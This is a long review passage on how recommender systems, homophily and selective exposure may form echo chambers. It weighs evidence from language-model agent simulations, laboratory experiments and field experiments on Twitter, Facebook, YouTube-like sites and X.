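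Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues cite two other simulators from 2026, Unicoon and PolicySim, in which ties change while a recommender runs. This comes closer to the full feedback loop than adding ties only once.

### Agreeable agents

Without recommendations, the agents discussing remote work remained divided. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, summarise conflicting results from other simulations on whether language-model agents polarize without special instructions. Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that networks of agents drift towards consensus unless researchers induce confirmation bias. Piao and colleagues (2025) observed polarization in networks that thousands of agents formed themselves. Letting agents choose their own ties may explain part of the difference.

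The first result limits what such simulations can show about confirmation bias. If a researcher has to write the bias into the prompt, the simulation can show the bias's effects, as a rule-based model can, but it can't show that people have the bias.

Jiang and colleagues also put language-model agents and rule-based agents in the same network. The agents' starting opinions came from 5,199 Reddit comments about gun control and abortion. The rule-based agents weighed their neighbours' opinions against their own original ones. After every round, each agent of either kind connected to the five others whose current opinions were closest to its own original opinion.

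Populations of language-model agents ended up less polarized than rule-based ones, largely because they gave up more of their original positions. Echo chambers still formed in every mixture of agents. Jiang and colleagues attribute them to the rule for choosing ties, which is unsurprising because it always connects agents to the closest opinions available. Since the language model did not choose the ties, these simulations show that agreeable agents can still end up in echo chambers, but not that they would choose to form them.

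In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulation from *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2025), in which a recommender selects the opinions that agents on a fixed network see. In one type of network, polarization rose by 0.590, very close to the original 0.584. Showing agents random or opposing opinions instead of similar ones greatly reduced polarization across the population, but it did not consistently make neighbours less alike.

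Sarangi and colleagues then moved the agents to a platform resembling Twitter and changed their memory and language model. The last column of the table shows how closely agents' opinions match those of their neighbours.

| Agent design | Final polarization | Similarity between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Original memory, GPT-4o-mini | 2.99 | 0.41 |
| Simpler memory | 2.64 | 0.19 |
| Simpler memory, no record of own past decisions | 2.39 | 0.12 |
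| Original memory, Qwen3.5-4B | 2.61 | −0.11 |

Agents with a record of their past decisions changed their opinions less from round to round, so the record seems to act as an anchor. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the population remained polarized, with widely spread opinions, but the echo chambers disappeared because neighbours no longer resembled one another.

### Separating mechanisms from artefacts

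Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because the results of a simulation that represents homophily correctly should change when homophily does. Describing the same person in a different format should not affect the results.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. Their 100 agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Opinions and ties stayed fixed for all 15 rounds, and agents saw only their neighbours' posts. The simulation therefore covers only one part of the loop, which is whom people choose to engage with among those they can see. The researchers measured the assortativity of replies and reposts. They ran each version 30 times and used GPT-5.2 for their main results.

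They first varied homophily in the starting network.

| Assortativity of starting ties | Assortativity of replies and reposts | Share within the same opinion group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.142 | 46% |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.247 | 54% |
| 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.287 | 54% |

Ye and colleagues emphasise how much the outcome changes after a modest increase in homophily. But each time the midpoint of the starting range rises by 0.10, the outcome rises by a similar amount or less, first by 0.105 and then by 0.04. The two columns calculate assortativity slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but it provides little evidence that the simulation amplifies homophily.

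The result's sensitivity to homophily comes from the mechanism being simulated. Real communities differ in homophily, so this sensitivity helps to show where an echo chamber is likely. Communities also differ in who holds the best-connected positions, and this affected the result too. When supporters of regulation held those positions, 76% of interactions stayed within an opinion group, compared with 69% when opponents held them.

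Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Ye and colleagues treat feed size as an implementation choice that should not determine the conclusion. That is debatable, because real platforms also control how many posts people see, so the effect, if real, could be a finding about exposure.

The increase in the first study may have been due to chance. Its p-value was 0.014 without any correction for the number of comparisons, and a larger study that the same team published in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found an increase of only 0.001 with GPT-5.2. Making agents active more often had no significant effect in the first study, but it raised assortativity by 0.07 to 0.11 in all four language models in the second.

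In the October study, rewriting each persona from a bulleted list into prose, with the same information, also lowered assortativity by 0.194 in GPT-5.2, more than the difference of 0.145 between the least and most homophilous starting networks. The agents nearly always chose the same type of action as before, but they replied to and reposted people from other opinion groups more often. People have no equivalent of a persona's format, so this effect is clearly an artefact and is not evidence about echo chambers. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the difference was only 0.002, so a researcher who used only that model would have missed the problem.

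Interaction between agents can make such artefacts larger. Ye and colleagues also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Changing the persona from prose to a list altered GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against opponents with fixed strategies. When two agents with the same persona format played each other, the same change lowered cooperation by 75 points, from 98% to 23%. In other comparisons, interaction reduced the effect. A feedback loop in a simulation can therefore amplify the effect of an arbitrary choice of wording as well as a social bias.

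A limit on agents' activity can determine whether a recommender appears to have an effect. When Sarangi and colleagues first allowed each agent 12 actions per turn, they found no meaningful difference between recommended and chronological feeds, because agents nearly always reached the limit. With a limit of 20, agents averaged 16.9 actions with one recommender and 15.6 with a chronological feed. Both figures were implausibly high, since the feed contained only ten posts. Asking agents to think before acting reduced activity to about two actions, and the difference between feeds shrank or disappeared.

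### The case for simulations, and a comparison with people

One defence of these simulations is that every empirical method is sensitive to researchers' choices. Experiments with people depend on who takes part and what the researchers measure, and rule-based models depend on their parameters. Ye and colleagues accept this but reply that other fields have developed standard checks for such problems. They also answer the objection that thorough checks cost too much, arguing that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A simulation used to suggest a hypothesis needs fewer checks than one used to recommend a policy.

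Larooij and Törnberg aim to find mechanisms that could produce familiar patterns, rather than to reproduce any particular platform, and they call their findings a starting point. Getting similar patterns from three language models is useful evidence for that purpose. It is weaker evidence about people, because the models were trained on similar text and may reproduce the same stereotypes of how Democrats and Republicans behave.

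The best answer to that worry is to compare agents with people. Li, Wertz and colleagues did this in November 2026 in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*. They showed feeds of 40 real Twitter posts to 13,835 agents over 20 rounds and tested ways to increase engagement with news. News received 1.1% of actions in unmodified feeds. The share rose to 7.6% when two news posts replaced other posts, and to 12.0% when four did. When the two news posts appeared near the top of the feed, the share reached 40.8%.

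Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news in their simulation with results from an earlier experiment on people. The effects had the same direction and roughly the same efficiency, which they define as the increase in news's share of engagement divided by the increase in its share of the feed. By a rough calculation, adding two news posts to a feed of 40 raises news's share of the feed by 5 percentage points and its share of engagement by 6.5 points, a ratio of about 1.3.

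This is encouraging evidence that agents can predict how people respond to a change in their feed. But the human experiment measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. The comparison also covered only adding news to the feed. Moving news to the top had a much larger effect in the simulation, but that may partly reflect how a language model reads 40 posts in a single prompt.

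Most importantly, the comparison covers little of the feedback loop. The simulator drew feeds at random instead of learning from the agents' choices, and the study measured engagement with news, not changes in opinion or the growth of like-minded groups. To validate a simulated echo chamber, researchers would need to make the same change for people and agents, then compare whom each group follows and what it comes to believe.

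## Laboratory experiments on single links of the loop

Laboratory experiments can isolate one step of the feedback loop in real people. If researchers randomly choose who sees a one-sided feed, any later difference in opinion comes from the feed or from chance, rather than from differences between people who choose such feeds and people who don't.

### Choosing what to read

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested selective exposure mostly by having participants state a view or make a decision, then choose articles from a list in which half the titles support that view or decision. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, combined 300 samples from such studies. The average preference for agreeable information was d = 0.36, where d is a difference divided by the typical spread of individual scores. This is equivalent to choosing agreeable information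 almost twice as often as disagreeable information. In a University of Illinois announcement, Albarracín called it good news that people will seek out the other side about one time in three.

A user with an opinion of about 0.32 would show the same preference under the click rule of Rossi and colleagues. The typical participant is therefore much more like a mild supporter in that model than a partisan who never clicks on the other side.

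The preference was 0.46 for political issues and 0.20 for business decisions. It reversed, to −0.39, when the information people disagreed with was more useful for a task such as preparing for a debate, though this result comes from only 11 samples. If the resident had to speak at a public meeting about the high street, she might well read the motorists' leaflet first.

People who had just received support for their view showed a weaker preference for information that agreed with it (0.16) than people who had received neither support nor a challenge (0.38). If that holds online, a feed full of agreement would make a user's next click less biased, which would dampen the loop. But the difference disappeared in the studies that varied support directly, so it may reflect other differences between the studies.

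Half of the samples date from 1981 or earlier, and 84% consisted of university students. The few samples that included other adults showed a stronger preference (0.66). Hart and colleagues also cite a 1965 review by Freedman and Sears, which argued that people outside the laboratory see mostly information they agree with because most of the information around them is of that kind. Homophily alone could produce this one-sided exposure, even for someone with no preference for agreement.

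### Searching for what one already believes

People using a search engine help to create their options through the words they type, whereas a list of titles gives everyone the same options. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people wrote search terms on topics such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, depending on the topic. They tended to lean towards what the writer already believed, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

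The correlation rose to 0.34 when people searched for the health effects of a food or drink they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm a belief. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her may type "coffee health risks" simply because she wants to know about the risks.

Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned one-sided search terms to 1,658 people. Afterwards, their beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term, with effects from d = 0.29 for crime to d = 1.39 for nuclear energy. When another 251 people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the change in beliefs came from the results rather than the wording of the terms. The effect extended to behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated drink, compared with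 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

These large effects come from fully one-sided searches, which most people did not write for themselves. An experiment that combined the two steps found a smaller effect. In it, 751 people reported their beliefs about caffeine, then searched either in their own words or for "caffeine health benefits and risks". A 1-point difference in initial belief predicted a difference of 0.64 points after the search among those who used their own words, and 0.55 points among those given the balanced term. The direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%, so most of the persistence would have occurred whatever people typed.

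Running a second search did not help. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap between the two sides, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. Changing the results required no effort from the user. When 770 people searched for how thinking ability changes with age, a mixture of positive and negative results raised their average rating from 3.28 to 3.88. A chatbot told to give balanced answers had a similar effect on another 793 people. Participants in both experiments found the broader answers just as useful and relevant. These two experiments compared averages, so they show that broader results shifted average opinion, but not that people with opposite views came closer together.

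The search engines in these studies did not need any data about the user. People can get one-sided information even from software that gives everyone the same answer to the same question.

### Weighing the evidence

Broader results changed the beliefs of Leung and Urminsky's participants, so they could not have been dismissing everything they disagreed with. Yet a famous experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), supports biased assimilation. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better done, and both reported that their views had grown stronger. Dandekar and colleagues based their rule on this finding.

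The experiment had two weaknesses. All the students read evidence on both sides, so there was no comparison group that read none. The students also estimated how far their own attitudes had changed, which people may not know. The political scientist Alexander Coppock avoided both problems in a series of survey experiments collected in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), including one with Andrew Guess that was also about the death penalty. He gave information to randomly chosen people and compared their attitudes with those of people who had not received it. People on opposite sides generally changed their attitudes in the direction the information supported, and by similar amounts. They can do this even if they judge unwelcome evidence more harshly, because a person can think a study is flawed without moving away from its conclusion.

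One can use the rule of Dandekar and colleagues to work out which strength of bias, b, fits this result. Suppose a supporter at 0.80 and an opponent at 0.20 see the same evidence, which favours closing the high street by 3 to 2. Each raises their old odds to the power b and multiplies the result by 1.5.

| Bias b | Supporter moves from 0.80 to | Opponent moves from 0.20 to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
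| 1 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The two move apart when b = 2 and towards each other when b = 0.5. Everyone moves in the direction of the evidence, with their odds changing by the same factor, only when b = 1. Coppock's results are therefore hard to reconcile with a bias well above 1.

But with b = 1, Dandekar and colleagues' two islands still end up at opposite extremes, because members of each island hear mostly from their own side and treat their neighbours' opinions as fresh evidence in every round. Coppock's finding concerns people who receive the same information, and members of different echo chambers do not. If opposed groups respond alike to the same information, a lasting division between them must come largely from differences in what they see and whom they trust. Selective exposure, homophily and recommenders then become more important to the explanation, and contact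 with the other side looks more promising as a remedy than it does in models with a strong bias.

An experiment with a single exposure also cannot rule out a slight bias. With b = 1.05, one round of balanced evidence would move the supporter only from 0.80 to 0.81, which the experiment could easily miss, but ten rounds would move her to 0.91.

### A slanted version of YouTube

The studies described so far test what people choose and how they respond to it. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the recommender instead. They built a site that looked like YouTube, stocked it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants.

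In the first three experiments, each person watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. A balanced recommender offered two videos from each side. A slanted recommender offered three videos from the same side as the one just watched and one from the other side. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates were randomly assigned a first video from either side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and immediately after it.

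The slanted recommender raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12. However, random clicking would also have produced a shift of about 12 points, because the slanted list contained more videos from one side. Whichever recommender they had, liberals and conservatives chose their own side only 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by clicking at random. The preference Hart and colleagues found would amount to about 16 points in a choice between one title from each side. Liu and colleagues' participants may have been less selective partly because they could not always tell a video's side from its thumbnail.

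Opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative, and designed the experiments to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They found two reliable effects of the slanted recommender, both in the third experiment, which was about the minimum wage. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who started with a conservative video became more conservative by 0.05. Slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarization or trust in the media.

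The recommenders differed less than it sounds, because the slanted list followed the last video, not the viewer. One click on the other side reversed the slant. Someone clicking at random would choose the opening video's side 75% of the time on the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53% on the next three. That averages 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced recommender. Over four choices, the 12-point difference amounts to about half a video more from the opening video's side.

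Liu and colleagues argue that they would have detected an effect of the recommender, because they detected an effect of the opening video. With slanted recommendations, moderates who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. But by the same arithmetic, these two groups' viewing differed by almost two videos, counting the first, which is much more than the difference the recommender made. If opinions move in proportion to the number of videos, the recommender's effect would be about a quarter as large and probably too small to detect.

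The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos from one side that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on anyone, but moderates responded modestly to which side the videos took. This is better evidence than the first three experiments provided that rising extremity adds little in one sitting, and it suggests that the side people hear from matters more.

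Slanted recommendations changed how long moderates watched. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations. In another, those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in their samples leaned somewhat liberal. If so, a real recommender that maximised viewing time could learn to show such people more liberal videos, even if the videos never changed their opinions.

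An experiment with about 1,500 participants found clearer effects on belief. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that simple changes to how a feed sampled and ranked posts affected what participants came to believe. The University of Copenhagen, whose researchers worked on the study, reports that such changes can increase both agreement and factual understanding. This need not contradict Liu and colleagues, since a belief someone is still forming is presumably easier to shift than a settled view on gun control.

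### Choosing whom to follow

A study by Proma, Baten and colleagues includes the tie loop. They described it in an earlier version, *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (2024), and the University of Rochester announced the study on 10 February 2026 in *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*. They recruited 163 Americans for hour-long sessions in which everyone took part at the same time and saw one another's answers.

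Each session had five rounds, each with a new statement about spending money on climate change. Participants rated the statement on a seven-point scale and explained why. They then read three other people's answers and could revise their rating. Finally, they saw six people's answers and chose three of those people to follow. In the "similar" condition, the software recommended people with similar ratings and, in the next round, showed participants answers from the people they had chosen. In the "randomised" condition, it recommended people at random, and only one of the three answers in the next round came from someone the participant had chosen.

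Participants revised 22.9% of their ratings in the similar condition and 27.4% in the randomised one. The difference was not statistically significant, but with at most 410 ratings per condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

Recommendations had a clearer effect on whom participants followed. Participants followed people whose ratings differed from their own by an average of 1.20 points in the similar condition and 1.55 in the randomised one. The people recommended in the randomised condition differed from participants by about 0.6 points more than those in the similar condition, so participants' own choices removed roughly two fifths of the extra variety. This is direct evidence of choice homophily. It also shows that link recommendation can still broaden people's networks, at least among strangers.

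Proma and colleagues also report that people moved towards their peers whether or not the software had matched them. The correlation between how far peers stood from a participant and how far the participant moved was about 0.3 in both conditions. This correlation probably overstates the influence of peers, because both are measured from the participant's first rating. Someone who gave an unusually high rating by mistake and then corrected it would seem to have followed the group.

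In the University of Rochester's announcement, Proma is quoted as saying that randomisation weakens the feedback loop and makes users more open to differing views, which goes further than these results. The experiment contained a loop, since participants' ratings affected whom they met, and whom they met could affect their later ratings. But participants saw a different statement in every round, so a shift on one question could not build up. Proma and colleagues also compared the conditions overall and did not test whether the difference between them grew from round to round. The evidence for greater openness is a modest difference in whom people followed.

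### A bias that passes through an algorithm

Glickman and Sharot came closer to measuring a full loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In their first experiment, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it classified groups as more sad 65% of the time.

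The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Suppose someone labels pictures by tossing a coin that lands on "sad" 53% of the time. Nothing in a picture then helps to predict its label, so the most accurate strategy is to answer "sad" every time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this slight bias, it always answered "sad". It reproduced the bias without enlarging it when they trained it on accurate labels with the same bias.

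A recommender can exaggerate a small preference in the same way. If a user clicks on 53% of posts from one side and 47% from the other, and the software has no other information about the posts, a ranking by predicted clicks will put every post from the first side above every post from the second, much as SimplePPR did with red and blue books.

Next, new participants judged faces, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the two answers differed. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's, also became more biased. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50% before they worked with the network to 56% on average while they worked with it, and to 61% in the last block of trials. When people took the network's place, the bias did not grow. Participants who worked with the same network but believed it was a person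 picked up less of its bias.

An original bias of 3 points therefore became about 6 points on average and 11 by the end, which would be a loop gain above 1. But nobody retrained the network on the new participants' answers, so this single pass through the loop does not show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off.

These tasks also differ from political feeds. Few people have a stake in whether a dozen strangers look sad, and a half-second glimpse leaves them unsure of their judgement. The network gave participants an answer to the question they were considering, whereas a recommender only selects what other people have said. Participants had no posts to choose from, no friends to agree with and no opposing group. The experiment shows how software can amplify a small bias and pass it on to people, but the amplification it measured does not carry over to opinions about guns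 or the minimum wage.

### From one session to months of use

The evidence is strongest for the links that lead to choices. People tend to choose information they agree with and people similar to themselves, and recommendations strongly affect what they watch and whom they follow. Search results and other people's arguments can also change beliefs, especially on subjects where people have no strong commitment. There is only weak evidence that balanced information moves opponents' views further apart, or that a slanted recommender changes established political opinions within half an hour.

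Liu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain for political videos in a single session. The slanted recommender shifted viewing by up to 12 points and opinions by at most 0.05. After adjusting for the videos on offer, liberals and conservatives differed by about 9 points in how often they chose a given side. If the two groups were half the opinion scale apart, which is only an assumption, a 0.05 shift in opinion would change choices by 0.9 points, so the loop would return less than a tenth of the original change in viewing.

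How far opinions move over months depends on whether the effects of separate sessions add up. If each session moved a conservative by 0.03 and the change lasted, ten sessions would move him by 0.3. If half of the accumulated change faded before each new session, he would never move by more than 0.06. Liu and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the videos, so their results fit either possibility.

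Laboratory experiments also leave out most of what makes a community. Proma and colleagues' participants followed anonymous strangers and could drop them without consequences, whereas the resident's feed includes neighbours she will meet at the school gate. She may take a shopkeeper's objection more seriously because she knows him, which would weaken an echo chamber. Or she may keep her doubts about the scheme to herself because her friends are campaigning for it, which would strengthen one. An hour-long experiment among strangers can't show which is more common.

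## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Experiments on live platforms keep most of the everyday conditions that laboratory studies leave out. Participants scroll through posts from accounts they chose themselves, often over years, while researchers randomly assign some of them to have one part of that experience changed for weeks or months.

### Whom people follow back

Partisans on Twitter mostly follow people who share their politics, but that could reflect offline friendships or the platform's suggestions. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) ruled out both explanations by testing how users responded to strangers. They created eight accounts that looked like ordinary people's and differed only in which party they favoured and how strongly. They then randomly assigned each of 842 Twitter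 users to be followed by one of these accounts, and recorded who followed back.

Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of about 14% for same-party accounts and 5% for the others. Democrats and Republicans showed the preference equally. If equal numbers of strangers from each party followed a user, about three quarters of the accounts the user followed back would be from the user's own party. In the two-island model of Dandekar and colleagues, this three-to-one ratio corresponds to a homophily of 3, at which the islands' opinions never converge if bias is above 0.5.

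The accounts also reposted political material from their own side, so users may have followed them for the posts rather than to connect with someone who shared their politics. This hardly matters for the tie loop, since following an account brings in its posts either way. A more serious limit is that the researchers picked people who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, so they were more political than most. The researchers had planned to follow 6,000 users over two weeks, but Twitter stopped their accounts from following anyone else after two days.

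People also cut ties selectively. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (2024) reports that users are more likely to block accounts from the other party than from their own. This supports an assumption behind the models of Sasahara and Cinus and their colleagues, in which the accounts people unfollowed mattered more than how they found new ones, but blocking is more drastic than unfollowing.

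### Less agreement on Facebook

The largest tests of whether feeds change beliefs come from the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting users of both platforms a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content. The users' political attitudes did not detectably change.

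Removing the ranking changed many things at once, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of like-minded content. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) targeted that content directly in an experiment with 23,377 users. They estimated the political leaning of each user and of the user's friends, pages and groups. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, they ranked everything from like-minded sources lower for a random half of the users. They demoted this content as strongly as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

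| Source of the posts users saw | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| No clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |

None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. (A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's scores, the same unit as the d of the laboratory studies.)

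The users' behaviour did show selective exposure. Those in the treatment group were slightly more likely to react to each like-minded post they saw, and slightly less likely to react to each opposing one. A recommender trained on these rates could restore the old mix. In total, however, the treatment group reacted less to like-minded sources and more to opposing ones, because their feeds had changed much more than their response to each post.

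### More of the other side

Nyhan and colleagues freed space in people's feeds, but more of it went to sources with no clear leaning than to opposing ones. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) tested exposure to the other side more directly by encouraging Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets they were likely to disagree with. The posts in users' feeds substantially affected which news sites they visited. Exposure to outlets from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party, but Levy found no evidence that an outlet's slant changed their political opinions.

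He also found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show users posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to them. The American Economic Association, which published the study, gives the example that a liberal who subscribes to MSNBC sees more of its posts than a liberal who subscribes to Fox News sees of Fox's. The recommender therefore partly undoes the rare choices that would broaden a feed, at the last step of the tie loop, where it selects which posts to show from the accounts a user follows. This may be because liberals who subscribe to Fox seldom click on its posts, in which case the algorithm is passing on their selective exposure instead of adding a bias of its own.

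Contact with the other side does not reliably reduce hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) contrast Levy's result with a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization. They suspect the results are mixed because "the other side" covers everything from genuine argument to demagoguery. The resident might warm to opponents of her scheme after a month of posts from a worried shopkeeper, but probably not after a month of posts calling cyclists parasites.

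### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments took some or all of the ranking away from people who were used to a ranked feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also moved people from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks.

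Before the study, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the random assignment produced two experiments. One moved some chronological-feed users to the ranked feed, and the other moved some ranked-feed users to the chronological feed. The researchers compared each group with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. The final survey had 4,965 respondents, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

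| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Conservative accounts followed | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this comparison had about three times as many people. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

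On the three opinion questions in the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had been using it all along. This is consistent with a ranked feed having most of its effect early and little afterwards, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study and may have differed anyway.

Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22% respectively. The share of conservative posts was 2.5 percentage points higher in the ranked feed (17.1% against 14.6%), and the share of liberal posts was 1 point higher (33.0%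 against 32.0%).

Among the political posts shown to Democrats, the conservative share was 9.3% in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. The algorithm therefore showed them slightly more from the other side, whereas a simple filter bubble would show them less. Posts by activists fit the filter bubble theory better, because in both camps the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly.

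### Accounts that stay

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in whom people followed. Participants who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists, than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off did not change whom people followed.

A ranked feed can affect what a user sees even after she stops using it, because she still follows accounts she found through it. Suppose the resident follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day. The ranked feed introduces her to five campaigners who each post ten times a day, and she follows them all. If she then returns to a chronological feed, the campaigners write 50 of the 150 posts she sees each day. That is a third of her feed, from one in eleven of the accounts she follows, and it continues until she unfollows them.

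Someone who has used a ranked feed for years will already have made many such choices, and turning off the algorithm does not reverse them, whereas turning it on for someone else can prompt new ones. Similarly, in the model of Asikainen and colleagues, a division can persist after its cause is removed. This asymmetry would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes when they removed the ranking but left people's friends and followed pages in place.

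Gauthier and colleagues checked this by comparing chronological feeds at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological setting, those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 9.0 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not, an increase of 60%. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the study. The algorithm's ranking itself added only about 3 points of conservative content.

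The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts posts by conservative accounts and the second counts posts with conservative content. Taken at face value, they would mean that the follows changed people's feeds more than the original ranking did, giving a loop gain above 1. The confidence interval for the first figure runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 participants supplied feeds at the end, and if they resembled the whole sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological setting.

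The reported rise from 8.0% to 11.7% is probably in the average share of followed accounts that were conservative. Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a greater likelihood of following any conservative account, but their confidence interval is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure among 556 people, and a chart in the same paper labels the outcome as a share. They collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the experiment.

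The claim that the algorithm's effects persist comes from comparing different people, because no one in the study switched it on and later off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

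The asymmetry might also arise partly because switching the algorithm on increased conservative content, whereas switching it off brought more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets and left the conservative share about the same.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments where people left Facebook, which cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the ranking. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving it before the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the threshold that the researchers in the 2020 study had set in advance.

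These results support a shorter version of the tie loop, in which people follow accounts because the feed shows them those accounts. Opinions also changed, but the experiment can't show whether people changed their minds before or after they followed conservative accounts.

### A shift in one direction

If X's algorithm had hardened both sides' views, Republicans would have become more conservative and Democrats more liberal. Suppose the average Democrat is at −1 on some scale and the average Republican at 1, a gap of 2. The gap stays at 2 if everyone moves 0.12 to the right, grows to 2.12 if only Republicans do, and grows to 2.24 if each side moves 0.12 towards its own extreme.

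The results look most like the last case. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Opinions may therefore have polarized a little because one side moved, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably. The ranked feed also showed Democrats a larger number of liberal activists. According to the echo chamber theory, this should have made them more liberal, but the experiment gives no sign that it did.

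A ranking that favours one side's posts can produce a uniform shift, whether or not users' clicks affect the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effect depends on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a feed can change opinions and ties than that personalisation drives people apart.

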